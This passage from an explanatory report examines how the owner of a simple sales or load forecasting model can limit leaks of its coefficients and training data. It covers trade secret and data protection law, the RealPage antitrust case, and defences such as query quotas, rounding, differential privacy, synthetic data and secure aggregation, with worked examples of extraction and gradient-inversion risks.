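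Contamination can also be indirect. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on public transport in Madrid that forecast metro ridership with a model trained on bus, road and train data but no metro data. The model's average error was 439 when its training data stopped before the test period, and 248 when the data continued through it. No real forecaster could achieve this 43% improvement, because it depended on data from the future.

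Meyer and colleagues then tested whether the effect still appears when related series are only a small part of the training data. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, of which seven were stock indices, and had it forecast the US S&P 500 index through the 2020 crash. Until the start of May, its average error was about 190 when the training data for the seven indices continued through 2020 and 217 when it stopped in December 2019. After that, the two versions did equally well. The size of the effect in the large published models is still unknown.

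These problems make foundation models look better than they would on next month's sales. They don't show that the models are worse than a simple regression, and an owner can measure this directly:

1. Choose a downloadable foundation model and a test period that starts after its training data ends.
2. Give the model only the history that the outsider has. For a supplier, this might be the retailer's past orders.
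3. Compare its errors with those of the owner's model and of a forecast that repeats the last figure.

If the owner's model typically misses by 40 units and the foundation model by 43, a stolen copy would reduce the outsider's typical error by only 3 units. The test should cover many products, because a few convenient examples can mislead. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which choosing four favourable test sets could make 46% of the models look like the best available.

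A foundation model is a good substitute for the retailer's model if a rival wants forecasts, but a much weaker one if the rival wants to know how the retailer's sales respond to price. The foundation model doesn't contain the figure of 150 units per dollar, and it can't estimate that figure without the retailer's sales history.

### What counts as a trade secret

The tests of value and availability also appear in trade secret law. The U.S. Code's *Title 18* defines a trade secret broadly enough to include formulas, methods, programs and compilations of data. Two conditions apply:

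- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret similarly. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A particular combination of information can be secret even if its parts are well known. A regression on price and promotion is a textbook method, but the retailer's combination of inputs and coefficients could still qualify.

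The directive's preamble, quoted in *The European Union's New Trade Secrets Directive*, explains commercial value in terms of harm. For example, information has commercial value if its unlawful use would probably damage the holder's finances, strategic position or ability to compete. An owner who has applied the second test already has some of the evidence of such harm.

Trade secret law gives less protection against someone who works the information out. Under the U.S. Code, improper means of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent derivation. EU law likewise allows someone to acquire a secret through independent discovery or by studying and testing a publicly available product. They may also study and test a product lawfully in their possession if they have no valid duty not to acquire the secret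 that way.

If the retailer publishes weekly forecasts, someone who solves for α from them has probably done nothing improper. If any supplier is allowed to try three settings in the planning tool, a court might decide that the coefficients are readily ascertainable and therefore not a trade secret. But a supplier who has signed a confidentiality agreement acts improperly by breaking it.

An analyst can memorise a model's three coefficients. Using them at a new employer could still be misappropriation, because the US definition of a trade secret covers intangible information. But a court needs evidence of threatened misappropriation to restrict the analyst's new job, and what the analyst knows isn't enough by itself.

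An owner who wins a US case can recover the actual loss and the other side's additional gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The owner has three years to sue after they discovered the misappropriation or should have.

### Compulife v. Newman and automated queries

Automated querying can be improper even when anyone is allowed to make a single query. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (Brasher, 2024), a US appeals court upheld a trade secret judgment against competitors who had collected millions of answers from a public website.

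Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices. It gets rates from insurers every month, often before their public release, and keeps them in an encrypted database. Anyone can enter an age, a state and other details on its website and receive quotes. Competitors used automated software to collect between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, then displayed quotes on their own sites, and Compulife's revenue fell.

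The competitors argued that the database couldn't be secret because the public had always been able to get unlimited quotes from it. Brasher answered that individual quotes might not be secret, but the whole collection still could be, since a person could hardly gather it by hand.

The competitors also pointed to weak security. One of them had obtained Compulife's software by sending an email that falsely linked him to a licensed customer, and Compulife hadn't checked the claim. The court still considered Compulife's precautions reasonable. Compulife encrypted the database and licensed its software, and the law doesn't require an owner to have blocked the method the competitors used.

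Scraping can still be lawful under this judgment. Brasher wrote that it "may be perfectly legitimate" and that much of the internet depends on it. But here the competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code, which they needed to do to extract so many quotes, and the court considered their conduct deceptive. The trial court awarded $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that amount in punitive damages, with every defendant liable for the whole sum.

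Compulife's secret was a table of rates, so applying the case to a fitted model is an analogy. The analogy is closest for a nearest-neighbour model, because enough queries can extract its stored sales records. The case may also help the owner of a large tree that takes 30,000 automated queries to copy. It helps much less with the retailer's equation, because a supplier can recover every possible forecast from three queries typed by hand. The ruling binds federal courts only in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, although courts elsewhere can follow it.

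### When a model contains personal data

A model trained on data about people raises a separate legal issue, whatever its commercial value. If the model counts as personal data, European data protection law (the GDPR) applies to storing, sharing and using it. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out how to decide whether a model counts as personal data.

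It concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model, or obtain such data by querying it. Regulators should consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time required and the other information available to them.

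Several details of the opinion matter for simple models:

- The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data. A low average is therefore not enough if one unusual household has a large influence on the coefficients.
- The assessment should consider direct access to the model. Limiting queries doesn't settle the matter if someone could obtain the file.
- An internal model may need less testing than a public one, because fewer people can attack it.
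- Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested.
- The owner should keep records of the assessment. Useful evidence includes the test results and the ratio of training data to parameters.

A small regression should do well on the last item. A ten-coefficient model fitted to a year of daily readings from 5,000 households has 1,825,000 records, or 182,500 per coefficient. The more cautious count, of households rather than records, is still 500 per coefficient. If the membership and attribute tests also find nothing for the most unusual households, the owner has a good case that the model is anonymous.

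It is very hard to argue that a nearest-neighbour model is anonymous if its stored records relate to identifiable households. The EDPB notes that models usually don't contain records that someone can isolate directly, but a nearest-neighbour model does. A tree with a leaf that covers only one household has a similar problem. The retailer's model of weekly product totals falls outside the EDPB's opinion, provided that no total reveals an individual customer's purchases.

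The opinion's test for anonymity concerns the people in the training data. A dose model that lets strangers guess the genes of patients who were not in that data could therefore pass the test. Data protection law would still apply to a stranger who used the model on an identifiable patient, because the patient's dose and the guess about their genes are personal data.

If an owner can't document the assessment, a regulator could conclude that the owner has failed to meet the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so owners should check the current text of the law before relying on the 2024 opinion.

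### Rivals' private data in a shared model

A shared pricing or forecasting model can pass private data between competitors without any theft. The US company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used private information from competing landlords to set rents and included features that limited price cuts. RealPage denies any wrongdoing but proposed to settle in November 2025.

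The landlords had supplied their data willingly, and it was the renters who were allegedly harmed. When a model pools data from competitors, the four tests therefore need a further question about whether sharing the data could break competition law. It may do so even if the owner would be happy for a rival to see the information.

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines competitively sensitive information to include data about a property that someone could reasonably use, alone or combined with data from other properties, to determine current or future supply, demand or prices. The definition also covers pricing formulas and strategies, and a landlord's settings in the software. For a retailer, the equivalents would include the demand equation, planned promotions and recent sales.

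The definition of model training explicitly includes regression and random forests, so a vendor couldn't avoid the terms by using a simple model. The proposed terms distinguish training from the later use of the model:

| Use of competing landlords' private data | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Calculating current rent recommendations | Prohibited, with a narrow exception for properties that lack enough data of their own |
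| Training a model | Allowed if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases |
| Training on rents in particular | Allowed only for a model that predicts whether tenants will renew after receiving an offer |
| Estimating local effects | No area smaller than a state |
| Showing the data to other landlords | Prohibited in almost all cases, even if old, combined or anonymised |

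The stricter rule for current use makes sense for simple models. A coefficient averages over many past records, while a current input can pass straight through to the output. Suppose a vendor gives every retailer this model:

forecast = 750 − 150 × own price + 100 × rivals' average price next week

A retailer who enters a price of $4 and receives a forecast of 600 can work out that its rivals will charge an average of $4.50. If it has only one rival in the area, it has learned that rival's exact planned price. Encrypting the model file or hiding the input from the screen wouldn't prevent this.

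The 12-month limit is also a useful comparison for the third test, but it comes from a settlement about rents. A price coefficient can still be accurate after a year, by which time a promotion plan may be harmless.

Private lawsuits over the same software led to a settlement fund of $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. A federal court approved the agreement, as Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The government's settlement was before a different court. In May 2026, the government was still defending it against criticism that it didn't go far enough, according to Perlman (2026) in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*.

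### How real thefts have happened

In Compulife, a documented case of theft through queries, competitors took insurance quotes from a database. They also used deception to get access to the software. Nobody in the case copied a fitted forecasting model from its outputs. The 2016 attacks on Amazon and BigML did copy fitted models, but they were experiments.

In *United States v. Pu* (2016), a case closer to forecasting, Yihao Pu copied files from two trading firms where he had worked, including data that one of them, Citadel, used to predict market prices. He pleaded guilty, but an appeals court sent the case back for resentencing because the trial judge hadn't properly established the financial loss. When someone copies a model, the firm's loss isn't necessarily equal to what it spent on development, so the second test starts from what the other party would do.

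Two cases can't show how common each route is, and court records probably understate copying through queries. An employee who downloads thousands of files may leave traces on the company's systems, but a supplier who enters three prices in a planning tool looks like any other user, so the retailer may never find out that the supplier has its equation.

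## Choosing access limits, output limits and secrecy

The retailer may never notice that a supplier has copied its equation, so it has to decide what the planning tool may reveal before it gives anyone a login. No single measure prevents every leak. For example, deleting the sales history from the model file and rounding the published forecasts each address a leak that the other does not.

| Measure | What it prevents or limits | What it leaves open |
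|---|---|---|
| Stripping stored data from the file | Reading past sales directly | The coefficients, which the file has to contain |
| Minimum leaf size | Exact sales from leaves with one record | Leaf averages, and changes between versions |
| Rounding forecasts | Recovery of ordinary weeks' sales | Unusual weeks, and coefficients if queries are unlimited |
| Delayed or less frequent release | Recovery of recent sales | The price response, which stays accurate for longer |
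| Aggregated release | Figures for small customers | Very large customers, and totals that differ by one customer |
| Restricted inputs | Queries at extreme or very precise prices | Forecasts at every permitted price |
| Query quota | Fast copying of large trees | Small regressions, and users with several accounts |
| Logging | Long automated runs that go unnoticed | Copies that take a few queries, and anything done offline |
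| Contract | Lawful reuse by suppliers and staff | Strangers, and breaches that nobody notices |
| Differential privacy | Detection of single records | General facts, and recent sales used as inputs |
| Secrecy about the method | Quick attacks by casual outsiders | Anyone who tries the few common model types |

### Quotas, logs and permitted inputs

A quota of 100 queries a day doesn't protect the three-coefficient equation. To stop a supplier from copying it, the retailer would have to allow fewer than three queries between refits, but then an honest supplier couldn't compare three prices.

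Under the same quota, one account would need 281 days to copy the 158-leaf regression tree. Three accounts working together would need 94 days, which is still too long if the owner refits the tree every three months. Ten accounts would need only 28 days, so the owner should set the quota per company, not per login.

Logs help protect the same models that quotas do. The search for a tree's thresholds produces queries such as $4.50, $4.25 and $4.375, and few planners would ask about a price of $4.375. Copying the equation leaves no such trace, so a confidentiality agreement protects the equation better than a log does. The agreement gives the retailer a legal claim if the supplier uses the copy, though it doesn't stop the copying. It is also one of the reasonable measures that trade secret law requires.

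Restricting the inputs makes rounding much more effective, because an outsider can no longer search for the exact prices at which the rounded answer changes. Suppose the tool rounds to the nearest 50 units and accepts only four prices for the product with the equation 1,190 − 138 × price:

| Price | Exact forecast | Rounded forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | 707 | 700 |
| $4.00 | 638 | 650 |
| $4.50 | 569 | 550 |
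| $5.00 | 500 | 500 |

These four answers are consistent with any price response between 100 and 167 units per dollar, and repeating the queries doesn't narrow the range. Rounding still gives only modest protection, because a line fitted through the rounded forecasts has a slope of −140, which happens to be almost right. An outsider can't be sure of that figure but may be willing to act on it.

### Releasing forecasts later or less often

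An owner can hide the newest sales by leaving them out of the forecast. If the retailer uses simple exponential smoothing with α at 0.3 and ignores the latest four weeks, next week's forecast becomes a five-week-ahead forecast. By the variance formula for this method, the typical error rises by 17%, for example from 10 units to 11.7. The outsider can still recover sales, but only those more than a month old.

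Publishing every fourth forecast costs nothing in accuracy on the day of release. Take the four weeks in which the retailer sold 120, 96, 123 and 119 units and its forecast rose from 100 to 112. An outsider who sees every weekly forecast recovers all four figures. One who sees only the 100 and the 112 has a single equation for four unknowns:

weighted average of the four weeks = (112 − 0.7⁴ × 100) / (1 − 0.7⁴) = 116

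An outsider learns that sales were good that month, but not that they dipped to 96 in the second week. However, users have to rely on older forecasts between releases.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee, which the other measures in the table lack. It applies to a training method A that includes some randomness. Let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let Y be any set of models that the method could produce. The method satisfies differential privacy with strength ε if, for every such choice,

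Pr[A(S) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ Y]

When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. Many practical methods add a tiny constant, δ, to this bound to allow for rare failures.

The limit on membership tests that Yeom and colleagues proved follows from this definition in three steps:

1. A membership test looks at the model and answers "member" or "non-member". Replace the tested record in the training data with another one, and the chance of the answer "member" can fall by a factor of at most e^ε.
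2. The true positive rate is therefore at most e^ε times the false positive rate.
3. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1) × the false positive rate. That rate can't exceed 1, so the advantage is at most e^ε − 1.

When ε is above about 0.7, this limit rules out nothing (it is 172 points when ε is 1), but the definition still gives some protection. Applying the same inequality to the answer "non-member" and combining the two results lowers the limit to (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1). Step 2 also restricts tests that rarely label a non-member as a member.

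| ε | Limit of e^ε − 1 | Combined limit | Most members detectable at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5 points | 5 points | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 65 points | 24 points | 1.6% |
| 1 | None | 46 points | 2.7% |
| 5 | None | 99 points | 99% |

An ε of 1 therefore still helps against an attacker who needs to be nearly certain. An ε of 5 guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks may be much less successful than it allows.

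### What counts as one record

The differential privacy guarantee covers a change in one record, and owners of forecasting models can easily miscount records. In a daily autoregression with seven lags, each sales figure appears in eight rows of the training table, once as the outcome and seven times as an input. If the training method protects each row with an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for one day's sales weakens to an ε of 0.8. A household with 365 daily readings, each protected separately at 0.1, has an ε of 36.5, which guarantees practically no protection.

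*Privacy Amplification by Structured Subsampling for Deep Differentially Private Time Series Forecasting* (Schuchardt, Dalirrooyfard and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in neural networks. One of the models learned from windows of 96 past hours and 24 future hours, so a single reading could appear in 120 windows. Standard calculations treat the windows as unrelated records and underestimate the leak. The paper derives a correct calculation for overlapping windows.

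Their guarantee covers the model's parameters and the forecasts it makes for other series, but not the recent values that the owner feeds into the model to produce a forecast. A retailer could estimate α with differential privacy, publish its smoothing forecasts and still let readers calculate last week's sales from them with the usual algebra. To protect those figures, the retailer would have to add separate noise to the inputs or the published forecasts.

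Differential privacy also doesn't hide the demand curve, which is a pattern across all the weeks. With more data, the method needs less noise, and the published coefficient gets closer to the true one.

### What it costs in forecasting

Protecting each record takes more noise when the history is short. Suppose the retailer publishes its average weekly sales using the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise in proportion to the largest effect one record can have on the result, divided by ε. If weekly sales lie between 0 and 1,000 units, changing one of 156 weeks moves the average by at most 6.4 units. At an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 9 units, which is tolerable. At an ε of 0.1, it is 91 units, more than twice the typical error of the retailer's equation. With 15,600 records, the standard deviations would be only 0.09 and 0.9 units.

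Schuchardt and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in larger models, using hourly data from 862 traffic sensors. The table shows the models' forecast errors. DeepAR is a recurrent neural network. Of the models they trained, DLinear is the closest to a simple forecasting model.

| Model | No privacy | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.124 | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.157 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
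| Repeating the same hour of the previous day | 0.251 | – | – | – |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.407 | – | – | – |

At an ε of 1, the error rose by 17% for DeepAR and 37% for DLinear. Most of DLinear's accuracy loss was already present at an ε of 2, so weakening the protection by raising ε from 0.5 to 2 recovered little of it. Both private models still beat the two simple methods, which had no protection. But the guarantee in this test covered one hourly reading at one sensor. Protecting a whole household's history would require more noise or more households.

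Noise can also ruin a forecast without providing a known level of protection. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), several participants trained a shared model on S&P 500 data and added noise to the updates they exchanged. The model's predictions were close to random, and its loss was 12% higher than that of a model trained centrally without noise. The amount of noise was set without calculating an ε, so an owner can't tell how much protection it gave.

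Methods for private linear regression are the most relevant to the retailer's equation. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) compares three of them on nine datasets with 182 to 21,263 records. Its own method, BinAgg, had the lowest or second-lowest error on every dataset. However, the experiments took each variable's permitted range from the data. An owner should set the range in advance, such as 0 to 1,000 units, because a range taken from the data can reveal the best week's sales.

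The two private versions of the warfarin regression showed that the choice of method matters as well as the value of ε. With as little data as the 100 records used for the private forests, there may be no good choice of method or ε.

### Releasing synthetic data instead

An owner who wants others to build forecasting models can give them artificial series that resemble the real ones. Amorim, Cerqueira and colleagues tested this in *Benchmarking Synthetic Time Series Generation Methods for Privacy-Preserving Forecasting* (2026), using 3,908 monthly and quarterly series from forecasting competitions. They trained a neural network on each artificial version of the data and tested the network on real data. They measured privacy by how far each artificial series was from the nearest original.

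The table gives their results for 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition. The forecast error is relative to a naive forecast's error on the training data.

| Training data | Forecast error | Distance to the nearest original |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 0.718 | 0 |
| Jitter (a little random noise) | 0.726 | 0.03 |
| Grasynda-P | 0.736 | 2.5 |
| TSDiff (a neural generator) | 0.906 | 1.6 |
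| Heavy Laplace noise | 1.224 | 14.6 |

Jittered data works well for forecasting because it is nearly the same as the original data. Heavy noise hides the originals but makes the data useless for forecasting. Across all the methods and datasets, better forecasts generally went with smaller distances from the original data, and the rank correlation between forecast accuracy and privacy was −0.78.

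The researchers' own method, Grasynda-P, was the best compromise. It divides a series into bands, such as low, medium and high sales, and counts how often the series moves from one band to another. It then averages these counts with those of similar series and generates a new series by moving randomly between the bands. Grasynda-P draws the values in each band from a smooth curve, whereas an earlier version used values from the original series and so could reproduce exact sales figures.

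The distances are weaker evidence of privacy than an ε. A series can be far from every original as a whole and still reproduce one unusual month, and Amorim and colleagues note that their measure gives no formal guarantee. Even the version with heavy noise had no such guarantee, because they took its limits from the data. The series contained no prices or promotions, so a retailer can't learn from the benchmark whether artificial sales data would preserve its price response, or whether the data would reveal that response to a rival.

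### The case for and against secrecy

Owners often keep the model type, the inputs and the error statistics secret, which makes attacks harder. A rival who doesn't know α has to estimate it, and someone who doesn't know the typical error can't easily choose a cut-off for a membership test or judge how much to trust an inferred promotion.

For a simple model, the extra work is small because there are few possibilities to try. Suppose a rival has a year of published forecasts and a list of ten inputs that the retailer might use. The list has 1,024 possible subsets, and a laptop can fit a regression for each in seconds. The rival will also know when the guess is right, because the correct equation matches the published forecasts almost exactly, apart from rounding, whereas real sales include random variation that no equation reproduces.

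Cryptographers follow a rule from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to stay secret. For a forecasting model, this means assuming that the outsider knows it is a regression on price and promotion, and then checking whether the remaining protection is enough. The protection is inadequate if it depends only on nobody having thought of trying a regression.

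An owner can replace a stolen key within minutes, but the retailer can't replace leaked coefficients because it can't change how its customers respond to prices. The coefficients are therefore worth keeping secret if a rival would use them, even though the method isn't worth keeping secret.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. A supplier who knows that the model has no input for public holidays can warn the retailer that the Easter forecast is too low, and outside researchers can find errors or leaks that the owner missed. Explanations also help people find errors, since a planner who sees "promotion: +240 units" may notice that someone has cancelled the promotion. The same figure helps a rival copy the model, so a sensible compromise is to show amounts to employees and only the names of the main inputs to outsiders.

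### Insiders and companies that train the model

Access control can't exclude people who need the model for their work. The retailer can give planners the tool instead of the model file, keep the sales history on a separate system and remove access on the day someone leaves. An analyst can still remember three coefficients, so the main protections are contracts and limiting the number of people with access.

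An outside company that trains the model is harder to restrict, because it needs data. Protected hardware is meant to isolate a program even from the company that runs the server, but Sander and colleagues extracted decision trees from both Intel's and AMD's versions.

Another approach is to disguise the sales figures before sending them. In *DECOY*, Segalini, Soi and colleagues (November 2026) tested how well this works. The provider receives undisguised inputs, such as the weather, and disguised target values. It trains a model to predict the disguised values, and the owner converts the predictions back. The provider knows the type of disguise and the range of the true values, but has no examples of those values.

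Random noise was the weakest disguise. A regression estimates the average outcome for given inputs, so the provider's model averages out the noise. Suppose the retailer adds noise with a standard deviation of 200 units to each of its 156 weekly sales figures. The provider fits the three-coefficient equation to the noisy data and uses its forecasts as estimates of the true sales. These estimates are typically off by about 48 units, compared with 40 without the noise. The provider also gets a good estimate of the demand equation.

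Other disguises mix or rotate the values but preserve differences between high and low periods. The provider looks for the direction in which the disguised records vary most, assumes that it represents the level of sales, and stretches it to fit the known range. Decoy, the method that Segalini and colleagues propose, removes this clue in five steps:

1. Subtract the part of the target that a simple regression on the inputs can predict.
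2. Reshape the remaining values to follow a bell curve.
3. Rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction.
4. Apply a secret rotation.
5. Keep only each record's direction and discard its length.

For each disguise, the table shows the best attack's error divided by the error of always guessing the middle of the known range. A value of 1 means no attack beat this guess.

| Disguise | Relative error of the best attack |
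|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.05 |
| Secret rotation with noise | 0.61 |
| Random projection | 0.67 |
| SiloFuse (a neural encoder) | 0.67 |
| The two strongest versions of Decoy | 1.00 |

These are averages over four datasets. The middle of the range can be a poor guess, so a relative error of 0.67 isn't necessarily a large leak. Decoy's protection also depends on the provider never seeing true values next to their disguised versions. A company that publishes its past sales would give the provider such pairs. On one dataset, when the true values of two series leaked, the relative error was still about 0.85 for Decoy but fell to 0.12 for SiloFuse. With 128 leaked series, the error was about 0.02 for both SiloFuse and a strong version of Decoy.

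The experiments used neural networks that predicted 32 values at a time, and the method doesn't transfer well to a model that predicts one number. A single number has no direction except positive or negative, so the last step would discard almost everything. Fitting a simple model locally is also easier than using Decoy. Decoy's first step already requires the owner to fit a regression, and for the retailer that regression is the whole model. The retailer can fit it on its own computer in less than a second and reveal nothing to a provider.

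### What shared training updates reveal

Firms or households may want to train a joint model without handing over their data. In federated learning, each participant keeps its records and sends a server only the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a server can often reconstruct the records from the gradient.

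For a linear regression, the reconstruction is simple algebra. Suppose the current shared equation is 1,000 − 100 × price + 200 × promotion, and a retailer calculates its gradient from one week, when it sold 612 units at $4 without a promotion.

1. The equation forecasts 600 units, an error of −12. With squared errors, the gradient is twice the error multiplied by each input, so the retailer sends −24 for the constant, −96 for the price and 0 for the promotion.
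2. The server divides the other two numbers by the first. The price was −96 / −24 = $4, and 0 / −24 = 0 means there was no promotion.
3. Half of −24 is the error of −12, so sales were 600 + 12 = 612.

Meijer and colleagues derive the same result for the last layer of a neural network and use a search to recover the rest. With a small standard network and one record per update, they reconstructed two consecutive days of London smart-meter readings almost perfectly. Updates based on two or four records were harder to reverse. Adding noise to the updates stopped most of their attacks, but an older attack trained on noisy examples still recovered a rough version of the data.

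If the retailer calculates the gradient from all 156 weeks, the server can't separate the weeks. But each update is a linear function of the current coefficients, and four rounds with different coefficients are generally enough to work out that function. The server can then calculate the equation that best fits the retailer's data, including its price response.

Simple models allow a safer design. A joint regression of sales on price and promotion needs only nine totals, such as the sum of sales and the sum of price × sales. Participants can choose random numbers together that cancel out when summed, and each can add its share to its totals before sending them. The server can then recover only the combined totals. The method needs at least three participants, because with two, each could subtract its own totals from the result to find the other's.

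### A retailer's supplier portal

If the retailer wants to keep the price response secret, the portal should show forecasts only for prices and promotions that the retailer has already planned. If suppliers order in cases of 24, the portal can show forecasts in whole cases, which hides small changes in the forecast without making it much less useful to suppliers.

Some suppliers need to compare prices, for example to decide how much of a discount to fund. The portal can offer them rounded forecasts at four fixed prices, under a contract that forbids using the results for other customers. Each supplier should see only its own products.

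The version of the equation that uses last week's sales also leaks sales data, because a supplier who has copied the equation can recover the newest figure with one query a week. Replacing that input with the average of the last four weeks helps only if the retailer updates the average every fourth week. If the retailer updates it weekly, consecutive averages overlap, and a supplier who knows one week's sales can work out another week's by subtraction.

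### A utility's household load model

A utility that trains a load model only on households receiving hardship support then has to keep secret which households were in the training data. Training the model on all its customers would remove that secret, but the utility would need to check that forecasts for the supported households are still accurate enough.

If the model has to use a sensitive group, the group's size largely determines whether the results will still be accurate enough to use under differential privacy. Suppose the utility averages each household's daily use, so that each household counts as one record, then limits the result to between 0 and 50 kWh and publishes the group's average. At an ε of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 kWh for 5,000 households, which is negligible, but 14 kWh for 50 households, which is more than many homes use in a day. A regression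 needs several figures like this, and they have to share the total ε.

Reusing the same households in many calculations also weakens their privacy protection. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) avoids this in a linear regression on London smart-meter data by using each household in at most one aggregated group. The total ε for a household then doesn't depend on the number of groups.

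None of this protects a household's own forecast, which depends on its recent readings and can show that nobody was home last week. Only that household and the staff who need the forecast should be able to see it. The utility should also keep the model file inside the company, especially if the model is a forest.

### A public agency's published model

A health agency that forecasts weekly flu admissions may want hospitals and researchers to check its model. Once people have downloaded the model, quotas and logs can't limit or track its use, and the agency can't recall a file that turns out to contain too much. The agency should publish a document with the coefficients, inputs and error statistics instead of the saved model file. Before publishing, it should remove coefficients for one-off events and combine regions with very few admissions.

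A forecast that depends on last week's admissions can reveal that figure before its official publication. Releasing the forecast after the official figure prevents this leak but delays the forecast slightly.

If the agency fits the model to individual patients' records, it may need differential privacy. It should then plan for every future version at the start, because the values of ε add up when the same records go into several releases. With an ε of 0.5 for each yearly refit, a patient whose record stays in the data for ten years has a total ε of 5, which gives almost no guaranteed protection. The agency can drop old records, refit less often or choose a smaller ε each year. With national data covering hundreds of thousands of patients, a smaller ε may reduce accuracy very little.
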